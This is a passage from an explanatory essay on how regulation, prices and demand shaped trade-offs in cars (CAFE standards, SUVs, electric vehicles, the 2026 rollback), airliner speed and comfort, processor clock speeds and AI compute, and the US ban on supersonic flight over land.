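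CAFE is a performance standard for the average fuel economy of all the cars a manufacturer sells in a model year. The calculation averages the fuel each car burns per mile, so inefficient models count more heavily. If a company sells equal numbers of 20-mpg and 40-mpg cars, one of each burns a total of 7.5 gallons when both drive 100 miles. The company's average is therefore 26.7 mpg, below the simple average of 30. A manufacturer that beat the standard earned credits, which it could sell to one that fell short.

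The CAFE standard for cars rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985 and did not rise again for more than two decades. The EPA's figures for that period cover all new cars and light trucks. Its estimates of fuel economy in real driving are lower than the results of the laboratory tests used for CAFE.

| Model year | Miles per gallon | Weight (lb) | Horsepower | Seconds from 0 to 60 mph | Light trucks' share |
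|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.1 | 4,060 | 137 | – | 19% |
| 1980 | 19.2 | 3,228 | 104 | 15.6 | 17% |
| 1985 | 21.3 | 3,271 | 114 | 14.1 | 25% |
| 1995 | 20.5 | 3,613 | 158 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 2005 | 19.9 | 4,059 | 209 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 2015 | 24.6 | 4,035 | 229 | 8.3 | 43% |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 4,354 | 258 | 7.5 | 66% |

EPA divides these years into three phases. Fuel economy rose quickly until 1987, when it reached 22.0 mpg, then slipped to 19.3 mpg by 2004, and has generally risen since. In the first phase, manufacturers improved their technology and also gave up capability. By 1981 the average new vehicle had lost a fifth of its weight and a quarter of its horsepower. *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption* (Klier and Linn, 2014) attributes about half of the rise in fuel economy in the early 1980s to lighter, less powerful cars. In the second phase, horsepower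 recovered and then rose far above its earlier level.

Since 2004, power and fuel economy have increased together. A rough calculation using Knittel's estimates for cars suggests that, excluding plug-in cars, about four-fifths of the progress between 2004 and 2024 went into fuel economy, compared with 30 per cent or less between 1980 and 2006. On the same calculation, technology improved by about 1.7 per cent a year, close to the 1.8 to 1.9 per cent that Knittel found for the earlier period. Manufacturers therefore seem to have kept improving their cars at about the same pace but put more of the improvement into fuel economy.

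Fuel economy standards and fuel prices followed similar patterns, so their effects on progress are hard to separate. Prices were high when the first standards took effect, fell while the standards stood still, and rose by more than 70 per cent between 2004 and 2008. The standards also started rising again in the 2000s. Knittel compared yearly progress in cars with both, and found a correlation of 0.64 with changes in the standard and 0.71 with the logarithm of the petrol price. He warns against reading too much into these results, which are based on only 26 yearly changes. For light trucks, progress had almost no correlation with changes in their own standard.

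Klier and Linn separated the effect of standards from that of petrol prices by comparing manufacturers. A new standard puts more pressure on companies whose cars fall further short of it, while a rise in petrol prices affects all of them. If the companies under more pressure change their cars more, the standard is probably responsible. They applied this test to American standards for light trucks in 2003 and 2007 and for cars in 2007, and to European limits on carbon dioxide. They also tracked when each company redesigned its engines, because a manufacturer can make only small changes between redesigns.

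In all four cases, companies under more pressure adopted fuel-saving technology faster. Makers of American light trucks also shifted from power towards fuel economy, and European manufacturers made a slight shift in the same direction. The evidence of such a shift was mixed for American cars. The comparison is imperfect because the 2008 recession and the government's rescue of some carmakers affected companies unequally, but Klier and Linn report further checks suggesting that these events do not explain their results.

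A later study, Watten and Anderson's *Attribute Production and Biased Technical Change in Automobiles*, is less favourable to the standards. They modelled the American market from 1995 to 2017 using household-level data. They conclude that rising petrol prices improved efficiency, that growing demand for size and acceleration offset this, and that the standards were "largely ineffective". The two studies address different questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. A standard can change what the most constrained companies do without having much effect on the whole market over two decades, particularly when the standard did not change for the first several years.

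The evidence on fuel prices is more consistent. Klier, Linn and Zhou describe two ways expensive petrol encourages efficient technology. Buyers will pay more for a car that saves fuel, and economical models sell in larger numbers, which makes improving them more profitable. They estimate that a 10 per cent increase in a vehicle's sales raises the efficiency of its engine and transmission by 0.2 per cent.

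Carmakers met fuel economy standards partly by giving buyers less power than they would otherwise have had. Klier and Linn estimate that if a standard raised the fuel economy of American light trucks by 10 per cent, the horsepower and torque buyers lost would be worth about as much to them as the fuel they saved. The loss would be smaller for cars. The case for strict truck standards therefore rests largely on externalities such as climate change.

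Economists often prefer to address such costs with a fuel tax. Knittel told MIT News that a fuel-economy standard makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more and use up part of the saving (the rebound effect). A tax encourages them to buy economical cars without making driving cheaper.

### Cars that count as trucks

The CAFE rules have always set a lower requirement for light trucks than for cars. Pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs) count as trucks. An SUV generally qualifies if it weighs more than 6,000 pounds fully loaded, or if it has four-wheel drive and meets off-road requirements such as ground clearance. The same model can therefore count as a car when sold with two-wheel drive and as a truck when sold with four-wheel drive.

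A manufacturer could therefore comply more easily by selling a family vehicle that met the definition of a truck. In 1975 more than 80 per cent of new vehicles were ordinary cars such as saloons and estates. By 2024 fewer than a quarter were, and SUVs made up 60 per cent. Lighter SUVs could be classed as either cars or trucks, and 77 per cent of them counted as trucks, the highest share since at least 2000. As buyers moved to trucks, more of the vehicles sold fell under the looser standard. Knittel notes that the sales-weighted average of the two standards changed little after 1983, even though the standard for cars was still rising.

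Ito and Sallee point out in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that if a rule on one attribute is looser for products that have more of another, manufacturers have a reason to add the other attribute. This problem also arises within each group of vehicles. Since 2011, the fuel economy targets for both cars and trucks have depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its wheels, and a larger footprint brings a lower target. The average footprint grew by about 5 per cent between 2008 and 2024. Cheap petrol can also lower the average target, because it gives people more reason to choose larger vehicles, as Leard, Linn and McConnell (2016) explain in *Fuel Prices, New Vehicle Fuel Economy, and Implications for Attribute-Based Standards*.

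The Transportation Department said in 2026 that the definition of a truck had discouraged manufacturers from making hatchbacks, estates and small vehicles in general, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*. From model year 2030, an SUV that qualifies as a truck through its off-road ability will have to meet all four of the official limits on clearance and angles, and a third row of seats will no longer help a vehicle count as a truck. NHTSA expects many SUVs and minivans to be reclassified as cars.

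It is unclear how much the rules contributed to the move to SUVs. Many buyers wanted the space, the high seat or the four-wheel drive, and Watten and Anderson's finding about demand for size suggests that sales would have grown without the rules. But the rules gave manufacturers a reason to encourage the change.

### Electric cars and the trade-off

The average new vehicle of 2024 had a record fuel economy of 27.2 mpg and was also among the heaviest and most powerful on record. It could reach 60 mph in 7.5 seconds, less than half the time the average new vehicle needed in 1980. This was possible partly because some buyers had switched to a technology with a different trade-off between power and fuel economy.

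A petrol engine large enough for hard acceleration spends most of its time producing much less power than it could, and friction inside the engine then wastes a larger share of the fuel. An electric motor is efficient even at low power, and it can recover energy when the car brakes. It also delivers full torque from a standstill, so the car accelerates quickly from a stop. In EPA's comparison of horsepower and fuel economy for 2024 models, more powerful petrol cars and hybrids got fewer miles per gallon, but battery-electric cars showed no clear pattern.

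Like the air tyre on the bicycle, the electric motor lets buyers have more of two attributes they once had to choose between, in this case power and fuel economy. Buyers must still trade range against cost and weight, because a longer range requires a bigger battery. Electric cars are typically heavier than comparable petrol cars, and a heavier car probably uses more energy per mile.

Battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which have both a petrol engine and a battery that drivers can charge, have already raised average fuel economy substantially. EPA converts the electricity they use into an equivalent amount of petrol, which puts the best of them at around 140 mpg. Between 2019 and 2024, the average for all new vehicles rose by 2.3 mpg, but without cars that plug in it rose by only 1 mpg. Seven of the fourteen largest manufacturers improved their overall average even though their vehicles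 that don't plug in became less economical. For example, BMW's average rose by 2.8 mpg, but it fell slightly when plug-in cars are excluded. Toyota's average rose a great deal with or without them, partly because it sold more ordinary hybrids.

Selling electric cars may have let some companies put less effort into the fuel economy of their petrol models. Under a rule that applies to a company's average fuel economy, each electric car a company sells lets it sell a petrol car that uses more fuel. The same pattern would appear if these companies had put their best engineers on electric cars, so it doesn't prove that the averaging rule was the cause.

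### After the 2026 rollback

The United States has since removed most of the pressure its standards put on manufacturers. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero. In February 2026 the EPA abolished its separate limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, for both past and future model years. NHTSA then rewrote the fuel-economy standards in a rule that took effect on 30 November 2026.

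The new rule lowers the estimated average requirement for model year 2031 from 49.3 mpg to 34.9 mpg, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). Manufacturers will no longer be able to trade credits earned from model year 2028 onwards, which ends a source of income for companies that sell only electric cars. NHTSA argues in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) that the old rules led manufacturers to design cars that did not match what American families wanted. It expects the change to cut the average cost of a new vehicle by about $1,290.

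California and other states, counties and cities sued in October, arguing that the new standards are not the "maximum feasible" ones that the law requires. The two sides disagree about whether the standards require any improvement. The Transportation Department puts the average for model year 2024 at 30.1 mpg, according to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*, which would make 34.9 mpg an increase. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the new standards require less than new vehicles achieved in 2021. Some of the difference may come from electric cars, which NHTSA now leaves out when it decides what is feasible. The suits were still pending when the rule took effect, as AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports. Because the penalty is zero, a win for the states would have limited practical effect at first.

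Even a manufacturer that complies with the fuel-economy standard will have room to add power. Until 2029 the standard rises by 0.9 per cent a year for cars and about 0.5 per cent for light trucks. If technology keeps improving at 1.7 per cent a year, companies can meet those increases with about half of that improvement in cars and less than a third in trucks.

The last time the standards went unchanged for long, between 1987 and 2004, manufacturers made vehicles heavier and much more powerful, and fuel economy fell by 12 per cent. But petrol was cheap for most of those years, and it is expensive now. On the day the government announced the new rule, a gallon cost $4.47, up from $2.98 before the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards*.

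The years from 2004 to 2008 may be a better guide to the effect of such an increase. Petrol prices rose by more than 70 per cent, and the fuel economy of new vehicles rose by about 10 per cent. If buyers responded in the same proportion to the recent rise of 50 per cent, fuel economy would improve by around 7 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, because stricter truck standards contributed to the earlier improvement and buyers may expect petrol to get cheaper when the war ends.

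The cars themselves will take time to change. Manufacturers redesign a model every four to six years and an engine every seven to ten, so they have already designed much of what they will sell in 2028. They may also hesitate to develop engines that a later government could penalise. If petrol becomes cheap again and the rules stay loose, petrol cars will probably keep gaining power with little or no improvement in fuel economy, as they did in the 1990s. The average fuel economy of all new vehicles would then depend mainly on sales of electric cars, whose share fell from 10 per cent in model year 2023 to 7 per cent in 2024, before any of these changes.

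## When buyers stop paying for more: comfort, travel time and computer speed

American car buyers kept paying for more power for decades, but airlines had largely stopped paying for more speed by the 1970s. Demand for an attribute levels off when buyers would rather spend the money for the next improvement on something else, even if they would still like more of the attribute.

Buyers stop paying for faster travel partly because each extra knot saves less time than the last. On a 3,000-mile flight, going from 200 to 300 knots saves five hours, but going from 500 to 600 knots saves only one. Flight time is distance divided by speed, D/V, so one extra knot saves roughly D/V² hours, and doubling the speed cuts that saving to a quarter. Even passengers who value every hour equally will therefore pay less and less for each extra knot.

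### Goods as bundles of attributes

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods for the characteristics they contain. *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) describes a product in this theory as a bundle of characteristics that satisfy the consumer's wants. An airline ticket, for example, combines an arrival time, a fare, some legroom and a small risk of an accident.

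Suppose a laptop buyer would pay $10 for each second cut from an eight-second wait, and $15 for another hour of battery life. Doubling the processor's speed saves four seconds, worth $40. A second doubling is worth $20 and a third $10. If every improvement costs the same, the buyer should take the first two doublings and then the extra hour of battery life. But if new software brings the wait back to eight seconds, another doubling is worth $40 again.

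Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made a stronger claim in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). The chapter *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle* says that engineers in the industries he studied improved performance faster than the market needed or could absorb. He called this *performance oversupply*. It creates an opening for products that perform worse by the usual measure but are cheaper, simpler, smaller or more convenient. Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014) gives his main example, computer disk drives, which shrank from 14 inches to 2.5 inches in diameter over five generations between 1975 and 1990. Each smaller type took customers from the larger one before it. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Christensen expected buyers to choose a product first for what it can do, then for reliability,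 convenience and price, in that order.

The evidence for oversupply is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a survey of experts on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples. In 78 per cent of the cases, the experts did not think established companies had exceeded customers' needs or were likely to. Only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory that the survey tested.

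Oversupply was uncommon even in computing, where the researchers had expected to find plenty of it. Customers' needs often grew along with performance, although Christensen and Raynor had written that processors were already faster than mainstream customers could use. When local computer networks became faster, people found uses for the extra capacity. Apple used the powerful processor in its 1984 Macintosh to make the computer easier for beginners to use.

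The experts were judging past events, and some may have been wrong about particular cases. Their answers also don't refute the weaker claim that demand levels off. The laptop buyer who chooses longer battery life would still benefit from a faster processor, so there is no oversupply. But a manufacturer that kept improving only the processor would lose the sale.

### What a three-hour saving is worth

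Economists can estimate how much air passengers would pay for speed by putting a price on their time. In *Some Applications*, Gronau (1970) argues that a traveller should choose a supersonic aircraft if an hour is worth more to them than the extra fare per hour saved.

Researchers can estimate what an hour is worth by observing real choices, such as whether drivers pay to use a faster toll road. Economists call these *revealed preferences*. Researchers can also ask people to choose between imaginary trips, which gives *stated preferences*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) describes the weaknesses of both methods. With real choices, researchers may measure the alternatives badly or miss something that mattered to the traveller. In a questionnaire they control the alternatives, but people may predict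 their own behaviour inaccurately.

The department's official values draw on both kinds of research and on income data. For personal trips by air, it takes 70 per cent of the median American household income, which was $27.20 an hour in 2015, because research usually finds that people value personal travel time at less than their earnings. It then multiplies by 1.9 because air travellers are richer than average, which gives $36.10 an hour. For business trips, it uses what an employer pays for an hour of work, including benefits, again adjusted for air travellers' higher incomes. *Treatment of Time*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, applies the same values to new rules and investments.

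The table compares the value of a three-hour saving with a $650 one-way economy fare between New York and London. The fare comes from NASA's *TO36 Hypersonic Study* (2021), a market study of very fast aircraft.

| Purpose of trip | Value of an hour (2015 dollars) | Value of three hours | Share of a $650 fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | $36.10 | $108 | 17% |
| Average of all trips | $47.10 | $141 | 22% |
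| Business | $63.20 | $190 | 29% |

On these figures, a typical holidaymaker should pay at most about $760 for the faster flight, and a typical business traveller at most $840. Concorde's extra fuel alone could have cost more than the extra fare either would pay to save the time. In the earlier comparison, Concorde burned about 470 kg more fuel per seat than a modern widebody over a 3,000-mile cruise, which costs about $235 at 50 cents a kilogram. Inflation since 2015 would raise the value of the three hours saved, but it would raise other costs too.

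An airline can still fill a small supersonic aircraft with people whose time is worth much more than average. The Department of Transportation warns that its values of time cannot predict how many people will choose a particular service, because that depends on how widely the value varies among travellers. Gronau estimated this variation from air travellers' incomes. He imagined a 1,500-mph airliner entering service in 1975, assumed that passengers valued their time at their hourly earnings, and ignored limits on sonic booms. With fares 10 per cent above normal, the aircraft would attract over 80 per cent of trips longer than 700 miles. A 20 per cent surcharge would cut its share to 35 per cent, and a 50 per cent surcharge to less than 10 per cent.

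These shares depend heavily on how passengers are assumed to value their time relative to their earnings. If they valued it at only half their hourly earnings, the share at a 10 per cent surcharge would fall from over 80 per cent to about 35 per cent. In Gronau's formulas, getting to and from the airport, taking off and landing took about two and a half hours of each trip, which a faster aircraft would not shorten. On a 3,000-mile journey, an aircraft three times as fast would therefore cut the total time only from about 8.9 hours to 4.6.

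Increasing aircraft speed further would add little to the saving. The table below uses the NASA study's estimates for New York to London and the official value of a business traveller's time.

| Cruising speed | Hours saved | Value of time saved | Gain over the speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 2 | 3.5 | $221 | – |
| Mach 3 | 4.5 | $284 | $63 |
| Mach 4 | 5 | $316 | $32 |
| Mach 5 | 5.25 | $332 | $16 |
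| Mach 6 | 5.5 | $348 | $16 |

When the NASA study's consultants asked people what they would pay, the answers were much higher than the official values imply. Demand was strongest at one-way fares of $1,275 to $4,250. Someone who pays $1,275 instead of $650 to save three and a half hours is paying $179 an hour, nearly three times the official value for business travel. People may have overstated what they would pay because the money was hypothetical. Some would also otherwise have flown business class, so the extra fare they had in mind may have been small or even zero. Blake Scholl, head of Boom, an American company developing a supersonic airliner, says it could make a profit at existing business-class fares, according to TNMT's *the return of commercial supersonic flights*.

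Airlines' behaviour suggests that the official values may be too high for very small time savings. In Airbus's figures for the A340, raising the cost index from 150 to 200 saves three minutes but burns 700 kg more fuel, which costs $350 at 50 cents a kilogram. At the official average, those minutes would be worth about $700 to 300 passengers. Yet an airline that considers only its own costs would not spend the $350, and it could hardly charge passengers extra for the time saved. The Department of Transportation acknowledges research suggesting that very small savings may have almost no benefit, but it values every minute equally because nobody has established a threshold.

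### Whether comfort replaced speed

A more comfortable cabin makes speed less valuable, because passengers have less reason to want the flight to end. For local personal trips, the US Department of Transportation values saving an hour in a seat at half of hourly income, but saving an hour of standing or waiting at the full amount. It also notes that travellers who can work on a laptop gain little extra working time from a faster journey. A good bed can therefore attract some of the same customers as a faster aircraft.

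Some kinds of comfort have improved for everyone on board. On older airliners, cabin pressure could fall to the level on a mountain about 8,000 feet high. The Boeing 787 keeps it at or above the level at 6,000 feet, because its carbon-fibre body withstands repeated pressurisation better than aluminium. High-bypass engines are also quieter than early jet engines. Manufacturers adopted carbon fibre and high-bypass engines largely to save fuel, so part of this comfort was a by-product.

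Airlines have given extra room mostly to passengers who pay for it. British Airways introduced flat beds in business class in 2000, and many airlines now sell a premium economy cabin with more room. In ordinary economy, *seat pitch*, the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in the next row, has shrunk from about 35 inches in the 1970s to about 31, and to 28 on some airlines.

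Reducing the seat pitch from 35 to 31 inches makes room for 13 per cent more seats. An airline that charges $650 a seat at 31 inches would have to charge about $84 more at 35 inches to earn the same revenue. On a seven-hour flight, the extra four inches of legroom would cost the passenger about $12 an hour.

Li, Geiselhart and colleagues, in *Using Global Market Demand Analysis to Guide Conceptual Design of Low-Boom Supersonic Transports*, faced the same trade-off while designing aircraft for NASA. They could fit 50 passengers instead of 40 by reducing the seat pitch from 48 inches to 38. Their model of passenger demand at first counted only fares and time, so it always favoured tighter seating. They therefore changed the model so that a passenger switches to a supersonic flight only if the extra fare is no more than the value of the time saved minus the value of the comfort lost.

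Passengers complain about cramped seats and then often book the cheapest flight. Their complaints may still reflect a real preference, because a booking shows only what a traveller preferred among the options they knew about and could compare. Fares are easy to compare on a booking site, but seat pitch may be hard to find.

American Airlines tested the demand for legroom in 2000, when it began removing rows from its economy cabins to give every passenger more space. It advertised the change widely but started putting seats back in 2003. The result is hard to interpret because the slump after September 2001 affected the experiment, as it did the Sonic Cruiser. Still, many passengers buy extra legroom when an airline sells it separately. Some value it at more than it costs and others do not, so giving everyone the same amount suits neither group.

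Comfort partly replaced speed for business-class passengers, while lower fares were the main replacement in economy. An average across the whole cabin would not show this difference.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

Buyers once judged computers by *clock speed*, the number of steps a processor takes each second, much as people judge airliners by how fast they fly. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes the race between the chipmakers Intel and AMD. When one released a 1 GHz processor, the other would follow with 1.1 GHz. The race ended around 2005. Intel had been working on a 7 GHz chip, but it gave off 150 watts of heat.

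A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. For years, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which offset much of the extra heat from higher speeds. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further without transistors leaking too much current. Running a chip faster also usually requires a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power rises with the cube of the speed, so a processor that is 20 per cent faster uses 73 per cent more power.

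Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called *cores*, on each chip. Under the same rule, two cores that each run at 80 per cent of the original speed use about the same power as one core at full speed, and together they can do 60 per cent more work. The gain depends on splitting the work between them. If only half of a program can run on both cores at once, it finishes 6 per cent sooner than on the single faster core.

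Clock speeds therefore stalled mainly for physical reasons. By 2025, even the enthusiasts who most wanted speed, cooling their processors with liquid helium, had reached only about 9 GHz. This suggests Cegłowski was wrong that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor. He thought Intel would not bother because most people did not need one, and compared this to Boeing being able to build a Mach 3 airliner but choosing not to.

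Demand was changing too. People moved from desktop computers to laptops and then to phones, accepting slower processors and less memory because they could carry the device everywhere and it was fast enough for photographs, calls and the web. Cegłowski noted that they now wanted better screens, longer battery life and faster internet connections. Batteries improved slowly, so most of the gains in battery life came from more efficient processors. Transistors kept improving, and manufacturers used much of the improvement to save energy, which fits the definition of redirection.

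### Cegłowski's comparison with aviation

Cegłowski used aviation to argue that computing as a whole was about to level off. He imagined an engineer at Boeing in 1965 who had seen airliner speeds rise from 170 km/h in the 1920s to nearly 1,000 km/h. Boeing's best engineers were working on a supersonic airliner, and the company expected its 747 to end up carrying freight once the faster aircraft arrived. The engineer would have had good reason to expect routine supersonic travel by 2014. Cegłowski argued that it never came because faster aircraft cost more and more to build and run, they harmed people on the ground, and existing aircraft were good enough.

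He thought all three reasons applied to computers in 2014. New chip factories were becoming more expensive, putting everything online had social costs, and ordinary devices did what most people wanted. He therefore predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014. Boing Boing's sympathetic 2015 summary, *After a rush, aviation stopped "progressing"*, went further and claimed that extra speed only encouraged sloppy programming.

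Cegłowski's prediction about the internet covers decades still to come. His diagnosis has held up fairly well for the uses he had in mind, since a phone several years old still handles calls, photographs and most websites. His account of AI has held up much worse. He dismissed worries about powerful AI and said that serious researchers would describe progress as slow and linear. He cited the best brain simulation of the time, of a worm with 302 neurons, as evidence of how primitive the field was.

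The change had already begun when he spoke. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto had used two graphics cards designed for video games to train a program that recognised images far better than its rivals. Such cards perform many simple calculations at once, which both video games and AI training require. Gamers had paid for years of improvement in the cards before AI researchers had much use for them.

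AI then greatly increased demand for computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the amount of computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. At the lower rate, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, would grow 32-fold. Better chip designs account for some of the difference, but much of it came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, so the growth depended on their willingness to spend. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $51 billion in the three months to October 2025.

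Clock speeds did not rise again with this demand. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, runs at about 2 GHz or less, slower than many home computers. But it can use up to 700 watts, more than four times the heat that deterred Intel, and data-centre owners can afford to cool it. The limit on clock speed matters much less for AI because developers can divide the calculations among thousands of small processors.

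Cegłowski was right that people wanted little more computing power for what they already did, but he couldn't account for uses that barely existed yet. Demand can level off for known uses and rise again when someone finds a new one. Likewise, if the tasks people give to AI models stop requiring greater capability, demand for chips could slow until another use appears.

Faster aircraft have not yet produced a new use on that scale. They mostly shorten trips that people can already make, and can save at most the length of the flight. One possible new use is crossing the Atlantic and back in a single day for business. In work for NASA, SpaceWorks calculated that a 13-hour day, with three hours for bags, customs and local transport, would leave two hours for business at Mach 2.1 and five at Mach 5.3. It found that only business travellers in first or business class would pay extra for a same-day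 return, and that the premium was small.

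## How restrictions changed supersonic flight and nuclear power

Since 1973, federal rules have banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, so airlines could not legally sell faster flights across the country, though some business travellers would have paid more for them. The government never banned nuclear power in this way, but it tightened safety requirements while reactors were becoming more expensive. When utilities stopped ordering reactors, the industry lost the chance to cut costs through practice. In both cases, people still disagree about how much the rules were to blame.

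### The Oklahoma City tests

In 1964 the US government was planning a supersonic airliner, and nobody knew how people would feel about hearing its sonic boom every day. The Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), chose Oklahoma City for a trial. Almost a third of residents had personal or family connections to aviation. Between February and July, military jets produced 1,253 booms over the city, usually eight a day and none at night.

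The strength of a boom is its *overpressure*, the sudden rise in air pressure as the shock wave passes, which engineers measured in pounds per square foot (psf). The FAA scheduled booms of 1.5 psf, the most it would allow the new airliner to produce while cruising, and then booms of 2.0 psf towards the end. Most of the booms were weaker than planned. Within eight miles of the flight path, the median was 1.13 psf in the first 11 weeks and 1.60 psf in the final weeks.

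University of Chicago researchers interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times, presenting the survey as a general one about life in the area. Borsky reports in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* that the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 56 per cent in the last. The share who thought they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely fell from over 90 per cent to 73 per cent.

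Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the FAA treated the 73 per cent as vindication. Opponents could point out that a quarter of residents had said they could not accept the booms, even though they lived in an aviation city and there were no booms at night.

Borsky thought annoyance rose mainly because the booms got stronger, and a comparison between districts supports him. In the last weeks, people living 12 to 16 miles from the flight path heard booms of about 1.0 psf, close to what people near the path had heard at the start. They were about as annoyed as the people near the path had been, although they had lived with booms for months longer by then. However, when the FAA reduced the boom pressure for part of July, neither the survey nor calls to its complaint centre showed any improvement. People in other cities did not seem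 to get used to booms either. NASA's *Quieting the Boom* describes a survey of six cities that Air Force jets flew over in 1967, in which annoyance fell at first and then tended to grow.

Borsky's main results leave out the 29 per cent of respondents who thought it improper to complain even about a boom that annoyed them. He suspected they were hiding their annoyance. They reported less annoyance than others, so including them would have made the booms look more acceptable.

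Many residents also believed that the booms were damaging their homes. Time's *The Home* counts 9,594 complaints of damage and 4,629 formal claims, but only 229 claimants received money, $12,845 in all. Engineers found no damage in their test houses, apart from fine cracks in the paint that vibration may have hastened. In later tests in New Mexico, booms of up to 5 psf caused no real problems. The Air Force approved a larger share of claims, almost half of 2,964, after 49 flights over Chicago and elsewhere in 1965. In Oklahoma, anger over the handling of claims eventually turned Senator Mike Monroney, one of aviation's firmest supporters, against the supersonic airliner.

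### The campaign against Boeing's 2707

President Kennedy committed the United States in 1963 to building an aircraft faster and larger than Concorde. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966, with the government paying most of the development cost. Its 2707 was to carry about 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. Air friction at that speed would heat the aircraft so much that the design needed titanium.

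In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard-trained physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. A sonic boom follows an aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it passes the speed of sound. Shurcliff estimated that the boom would cover a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. At a width of 50 miles, an aircraft carrying 300 people at supersonic speed for 2,000 miles would expose 100,000 square miles to its boom, roughly the area of Colorado. He also argued that nobody would get used to booms, because wind and temperature could make the jolt at one house twice as strong as at another a few hundred feet away.

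Environmental groups joined the campaign, and atmospheric scientists warned that exhaust at high altitude could erode the ozone layer. Economists doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself. In 1971 Congress stopped the funding, and Boeing cancelled the 2707. Members of Congress could have voted against it for any of these reasons, so the vote does not prove that noise ended the programme. NASA's history concludes that the programme was too ambitious for the technology of its time.

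The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land two years later, so the ban cannot have directly ended the 2707, although Boeing had good reason to expect some restriction. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. The agency therefore restricted speed itself, while acknowledging that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. In 1978 it also barred flights to and from American airports from causing booms that reached the coast.

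### Why no successor followed

Boom Supersonic blames the ban for much of what happened next, but the company has a financial interest in supersonic flight over land. It hopes to sell its planned airliner, Overture, for about $200 million per plane, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate*, and airlines would have more reason to buy it if it could fly supersonic over land.

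Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that supersonic travel should have started with business jets. Small aircraft are easier to make quiet, and their buyers will pay a lot to save time. But business jets fly 75 per cent of their miles over land, so the ban on supersonic flight over land meant that a supersonic one would rarely have been faster. Dassault, Gulfstream and Cessna all looked at the market and decided against entering it. If Boom is right, the ban prevented the industry from building small, expensive aircraft and learning from them how to build larger ones.

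Boom also suspects that the United States wanted to protect its manufacturers from Concorde, since a government worried about noise would have limited noise instead of speed. A simpler explanation is that the FAA failed to find an acceptable noise level, though protecting Boeing may also have been a motive.

The other side blames fuel and development costs, which made Concorde a poor investment even over the Atlantic, where supersonic flight stayed legal. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* points out that a new airliner for that route never needed the ban lifted, and identifies engines as the main obstacle. No established manufacturer would build an engine for Boom's Overture airliner, so Boom is developing its own. Boom itself calls Concorde's economics unworkable and says the Boeing 2707's would have been worse. It also claims airlines would now buy more than 1,000 small supersonic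 airliners even without supersonic flights over land. If so, the ban no longer keeps such an aircraft off the market.

The two explanations overlap, because a ban means the manufacturer must spread the development cost over fewer aircraft. Suppose a supersonic jet costs $10 billion to develop. A manufacturer that can sell 100 for ocean routes must recover $100 million from each, but only $25 million if land routes raise sales to 400. The ban could therefore make a jet unprofitable even if its engine and the price of fuel stayed the same.

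Manufacturers' decisions after the ban ends would help show whether the ban or cost was the main obstacle. If it was the ban, established makers of business jets should start supersonic projects soon afterwards, even if engines and fuel prices hardly change. If it was cost, they should wait until engines improve, and the first successful aircraft could well appear on ocean routes.

Early signs suggest that cost is holding supersonic flight back. Boeing and Airbus have not joined Boom in developing supersonic airliners. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reports that Boom's factory in North Carolina has been mostly idle since it was completed in 2024, and that the company is setting up production of gas turbines for AI data centres. United Airlines has a conditional agreement to buy Overture, but its head, Scott Kirby, puts the aircraft's chances of entering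 service at 50-50. This is weak evidence while the ban remains in force, because a manufacturer might sensibly wait for the final rule before spending billions.

### Supersonic flight without a boom

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December of that year and set a noise standard in its place. The FAA missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal would let civil aircraft fly supersonically over land if no boom stronger than 0.11 psf reached the ground. That limit is about a tenth of the median boom near the flight path in the first weeks at Oklahoma City, and about one-eighteenth of Concorde's boom.

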